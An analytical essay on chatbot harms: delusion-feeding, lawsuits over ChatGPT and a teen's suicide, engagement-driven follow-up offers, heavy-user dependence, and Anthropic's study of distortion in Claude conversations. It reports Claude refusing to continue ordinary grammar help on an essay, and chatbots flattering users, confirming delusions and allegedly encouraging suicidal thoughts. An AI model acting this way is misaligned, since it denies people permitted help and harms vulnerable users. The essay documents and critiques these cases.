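Shroff's July article mentions growing reports of "AI psychosis", a nonclinical term for delusions that long chatbot conversations may have fed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital, and three died. In one conversation, ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

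OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Many of them would have had these symptoms without ChatGPT, but the estimate can't show how many.

OpenAI and MIT studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The MIT Media Lab cautions that such correlations are not causal, and lonely or distressed people may talk to chatbots more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the safety researchers' idea of suggesting breaks during very long sessions then lapsed for months. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough.

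A more direct worry about chatbait is that safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. An offer that is harmless in itself can therefore keep a vulnerable user talking into the part of the conversation where the safeguards work worst.

Shroff also cites a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who killed himself in April 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that his parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. They also allege that OpenAI could have blocked such conversations automatically, as it does with some requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to.

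OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied in a court filing that ChatGPT had caused it. According to the filing, as described by Claims Journal (2025), ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and he told it that his suicidal thoughts had begun several years before he first used it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also objected that the family had quoted only selected parts of the chats, and that it gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

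The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still write other messages that make things worse. It is harder to determine what effect those messages had and whether OpenAI is legally responsible for it. Outsiders cannot judge the effect without the transcripts.

The case is still at an early stage, and no court has decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Raine's death. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the case with 12 similar lawsuits (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). The judge now in charge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

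Eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026, mainly alleging that it made false claims about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states treat the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence. This allegation is close to Shroff's argument but is so far unproven. The lawsuits could produce better evidence than either side has published, because courts can order OpenAI to hand over internal messages and test results.

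### Newer models

OpenAI has since replaced the models behind most of these cases. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, flattered users less and challenged delusions. Stanford psychiatrists who tested it with Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, despite protests from users who found its successor, GPT-5.2, cold.

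Less flattery does not necessarily mean less chatbait, since a curt answer can end with an unnecessary offer as easily as a warm one. Shroff's article came out the month after GPT-5 did, and follow-up offers were still common enough for her to write about. There seems to be no published test of how often the newest models make these offers, so it is unclear whether chatbait has declined. Researchers could test this fairly simply by sending the same few hundred questions to each chatbot, counting the answers that end with an offer, and accepting the offers to see what they get.

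## People who consult AI all day

Shroff's December 2025 article describes people who keep talking to chatbots without needing chatbait, and it calls them LLeMmings, a pun on LLM and lemmings. Tim Metz, a 44-year-old content marketer, uses AI for up to eight hours a day, sometimes with six sessions running at once. He asks it for advice on marriage and parenting, and in the grocery store he photographs fruit to check whether it is ripe. He fears the "Google Maps-ification" of his mind, a reference to how many people now depend on GPS to get around.

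Metz worried that a large tree near his house might fall, so he sent Claude photographs, and it suggested that he sleep elsewhere. He and his family spent the night at a friend's. Some branches fell, but the tree stayed up. He told Shroff that he "would have never left the house" without Claude. Briefly's *The People Outsourcing Their Thinking to AI* reproduces the opening paragraphs of the article, which include this quote.

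The advice wasn't obviously bad, since a falling tree can kill and a night at a friend's is a small inconvenience. But Claude could not inspect the roots or test the trunk for rot, as a tree surgeon would. The episode is better evidence of how much Metz trusts Claude than of any harm Claude did him.

James Bedford, who develops AI strategies for classrooms at the University of New South Wales, was on a train when he noticed his reliance on AI. A woman had dropped an AirPod between the seats, and his first instinct was to ask ChatGPT how to get it out. He then gave up AI for a month. He told Shroff that it was like thinking for himself "for the first time in a long time" but that he "still went straight back to AI afterwards". Alan Jacobs, the Baylor professor who had questioned chatbots about Satan, reprints the passage on his blog, ayjay.

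Bedford had described the same month more favorably in Edutopia's *What a 30-Day Break From AI Taught Me About My Teaching* (2025). He worked more slowly and his first drafts were messier, but he thought they captured his ideas more precisely. He wrote that he had since gone back to using AI, far more intentionally. Perhaps his resolve faded over the following months, or perhaps he used AI as much as before but with more thought. Either way, he could still do the work without it, which suggests that his reliance on AI was a habit rather than a loss of ability.

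Other interviewees were less sure of their abilities. Ines Lee, an economist in London, sometimes can't start meaningful work without consulting AI and feels her critical thinking may be suffering. Mike Kentz, an AI-literacy consultant, now asks chatbots for feedback on the kind of emails he once wrote with confidence.

A tech worker in her twenties asked Claude questions she knew it couldn't answer. When her friends stayed out late, she asked how likely they were to be safe, and when she lost her phone, she asked for the odds of identity theft. She wanted reassurance, according to Broken House Company's *The rise of AI dependency*, a detailed retelling of Shroff's article.

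### Why people keep asking

Tim Requarth, a neuroscientist, told Shroff that some kinds of thinking take a lot of energy and that the brain takes shortcuts to save it. A chatbot is always available to do the work. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means doing something outside one's head to make a mental task easier, such as writing a shopping list. Evan Risko, who studies it at the University of Waterloo, told TIME (2026) that AI is starting to creep into "the things we thought were cognitively ours".

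This account fits Bedford well. For two years ChatGPT had saved him effort on lesson ideas and meeting summaries, so it became the first thing he thought of, even when the problem was an AirPod under a seat.

That explanation doesn't fit the tech worker, who knew that Claude had no information about where her friends were. Carl Erik Fisher, an addiction psychiatrist, gave Shroff another one. A chatbot will answer any question, and even an unhelpful answer lets an anxious person avoid sitting with the discomfort. The relief rewards them for asking, whether or not the answer is true, so they are more likely to ask again when the next worry comes.

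Anxious people also seek reassurance from partners and friends, who, unlike chatbots, eventually lose patience. Clinicians writing in The New York Times in March 2026 argued that a partner's exasperation can push someone to get professional help, according to *AI reassurance and the mental health risk* (Chaedrol's Washington Horizon, 2026).

Both explanations apply general psychology to a handful of interviews, so they are plausible but unproven. If AI companies made chatbots more accurate, people who want to save effort would benefit, but people who ask unanswerable questions would not, and might even find the chatbot's reassurance more convincing.

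### Reminders and interruptions

Sam Altman said in the summer of 2025 that people rely on ChatGPT too much. He described young people who feel they can't make any decision without telling it everything, and said this "feels really bad to me". But someone who can't start work without ChatGPT is unlikely to cancel a subscription. According to Broken House Company, many heavy users spend hundreds of dollars a month on AI, and OpenAI reportedly hopes to have about 200 million paying subscribers by 2030.

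OpenAI has taken some steps against overuse. Study mode leads students towards an answer with questions and hints, although a student who just wants the answer can switch it off. In August 2025, the company added reminders to take a break during long sessions, which users can dismiss with a click. Metz might see these reminders, but the tech worker probably wouldn't, since the tech worker's questions could be short and hours apart.

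Fisher suggested that a chatbot could tell users that they were overthinking and should go for a walk. Anthropic has been experimenting with something similar. Kentz was rehearsing a presentation with Claude on a flight and growing defensive about its feedback when Claude told him, "You're spiraling, and you need to chill out."

That may have been good advice. In another case, however, Claude refused to keep helping a user edit an essay, told them to submit their application, and said it would ignore further requests for "micro-edits". The user had only wanted help with grammar. Other users have reported similar refusals.

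Claude cannot easily tell a careful applicant from a perfectionist who has been up all night, because a tenth request for a small correction looks much the same from either. The facts that distinguish them, such as whether the person has slept or could bear to stop, may never appear in the conversation. Claude obstructs ordinary work if it interrupts too readily, but it will miss people who hide their distress if it waits for clear signs.

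Anthropic's instructions for long conversations may have contributed to the problem. UX Magazine quotes some that users found in Claude's displayed reasoning, which told it to evaluate claims critically and watch for signs of mania or psychosis. These instructions are sensible when a user may be delusional, but they may also lead Claude to see problems in an essay.

Users can also set their own limits. Bedford and a friend, Sandro Rybarik, turned his month off AI into a public challenge called NoAIDecember, which is billed as "not anti-AI" but a rest from it. Several thousand people had signed up for the 2025 edition when Shroff wrote her article. Kentz planned to take part, though he was sorry to lose ChatGPT's help with his Christmas shopping.

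### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Interviews with a few heavy users who agreed to talk cannot show how common the problem is. Shroff's interviewees are also unusual, since Bedford and Kentz work on AI for a living and Lee writes about it online. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites her article as anecdotal evidence that some people have come to rely on AI to function day to day. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, looked for related patterns in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

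One Claude model filtered out conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of distortion. Anthropic gives these rates for severe potential:

| What may be distorted | What a severe case looks like | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
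| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions, in different parts of life, to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. These figures include moderate cases, so they are not directly comparable with the table. The most common problem with actions was Claude writing complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives. The man in Washington State who wanted a letter for his wife's door asked ChatGPT for something similar.

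Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day. If one in a thousand has severe potential, that would be 100,000 conversations a day. At the measured rate for beliefs, 0.076 percent, it would be 76,000. A few users in crisis could account for many of these conversations, so the number of people could be lower. The calculation assumes that Claude's rate applies to other chatbots, which the researchers doubt.

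The study measures potential because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next. Suppose two people ask Claude for a breakup message and send it unchanged. One feels it said exactly what she meant and the other regrets it the next morning, but their transcripts could be identical. Futurism reported that one in 1,300 conversations "led to reality distortion", but the study measured only the potential for it.

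Some users told Claude what happened next. In 0.048 percent of conversations, a user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 percent, of having acted against their own values. People who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

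The ratings are rough. They were within one level of a human's rating more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases.

The method is also poorly suited to finding LLeMmings. It examines each conversation separately, so Metz's questions about fruit, his marriage and the tree could look like ordinary requests from several people. The study found severe reliance, where a user seems unable to function without AI, in about one in 2,500 conversations. One group of these users asked for guidance on almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. Metz's reliance probably wouldn't count as severe, since he holds a job and worries about his habit.

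### Whether everyone already knows

Jacobs thinks articles like Shroff's are pointless. "Everyone knows," he writes, and journalists keep telling the story because they believe repetition will give people some resistance.

He is right about Shroff's interviewees, who describe their own problem clearly. But Sharma and colleagues found that many users don't seem to see one. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have gone against their own values by acting on Claude's judgments or scripts, but users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Someone who thinks Claude has helped uncover a conspiracy is unaware of the problem that everyone supposedly knows about.

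Jacobs may still be right that such stories change little. Bedford understood the problem well enough to start a campaign, but he went straight back to using AI. Thousands of people joined the campaign, which is only weak evidence against Jacobs's view because signing up for December doesn't show what they did in January.

The high ratings could also affect later models through training on human feedback. The researchers tested this with a reward model, using 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgment. When they selected the answers that the reward model scored highest, the share in which Claude took over hardly changed. This is better than the increase the thumbs-up ratings suggested, but it also means this training would not correct the problem.

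In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. People may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. Or users may have sent fewer complaints about simple errors as the models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. The researchers could not check the trend in ordinary conversations because Anthropic does not keep them long enough.

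### Loneliness and AI companions

Some people depend on chatbots more for company than for decisions. About 27 percent of US adults who use the internet have some kind of significant emotional or social tie with AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026).

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68 percent had asked AI for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate this companionship medium than high or low.

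Respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. But around 93 percent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most companion users did too. Even if everyone without such a friendship used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have one.

The survey can't show why companion users are lonelier. Lonely people may turn to AI, time with AI may replace time with other people, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may cause both the loneliness and the AI use. Any of these would produce the same correlation when people are surveyed only once. Gallup also found more loneliness among young people who often talk online with strangers or online-only friends, so the pattern is not unique to chatbots.

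Randomly assigning people to different conditions can separate these explanations. OpenAI and MIT's month-long 2025 study randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. But participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond a daily minimum, so the link between heavy use and loneliness is only a correlation. Columbia Magazine overstates the evidence when it writes that people who rely on voice bots for companionship "end up feeling more lonely".

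A companion OpenAI and MIT study of real ChatGPT use found that emotional conversations were rare overall and concentrated in a small group of users. An average over all users would therefore poorly represent the people most at risk.

Sharma and colleagues also cite two randomized trials of sustained use, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to psychological or social well-being. In one, led by Lennart Luettgau, about three quarters of people who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice, so Metz is not unusual in acting on what a chatbot tells him. These trials weaken the case for chatbots as a remedy for loneliness, but the lack of a clear benefit doesn't show that chatbots are harmful.

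### Whether reliance weakens thinking

Sharma and colleagues consider a loss of skill harmful only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately, to judge what matters, or to act on that judgment. Their example of a harmless loss is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. By this standard, Kentz's emails are mostly a matter of convenience, while the decline Lee fears in her critical thinking would be serious.

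Requarth has had trouble with the same distinction. In his newsletter, The Third Hemisphere, he recalls that when a friend asked what was wrong with using Google Maps instead of a paper map, he had a strong intuition but couldn't justify it well.

Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* points out that calculators and television prompted similar fears. It also describes a University College London experiment in which people set external reminders for a task. The part of the brain that normally tracks future plans was then less active, which the article presents as a sensible way to avoid duplicating work. This is a good defense of reminders, but it is less reassuring about chatbots, because people need critical thinking to notice when a chatbot is wrong.

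The direct evidence varies in quality. The Baffler reports that Michael Gerlich of the Swiss Business School studied more than 650 people and found that frequent AI users did worse on critical thinking, especially if they were young. This is another correlation, which could arise because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. TIME suggests that experts and people who enjoy thinking may be able to use AI with less risk to their own thought.

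In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT had weaker connectivity between brain regions than those who wrote unaided, and many could not quote from what they had just written. But the study had only 54 participants, and lower brain activity during an easier task does not prove a lasting loss.

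*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports a larger experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who had access to GPT-4 while practicing math did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without it, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group practiced with a version that gave hints instead of answers, much as study mode does, and did about as well on the exam as students who had practiced without AI.

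Bastani's experiment is good evidence that chatbots can stop students from learning a skill, and that designing the chatbot differently can largely prevent this. It does not show that adults like Metz and Lee lose skills they already have. Establishing that would take years of observation.
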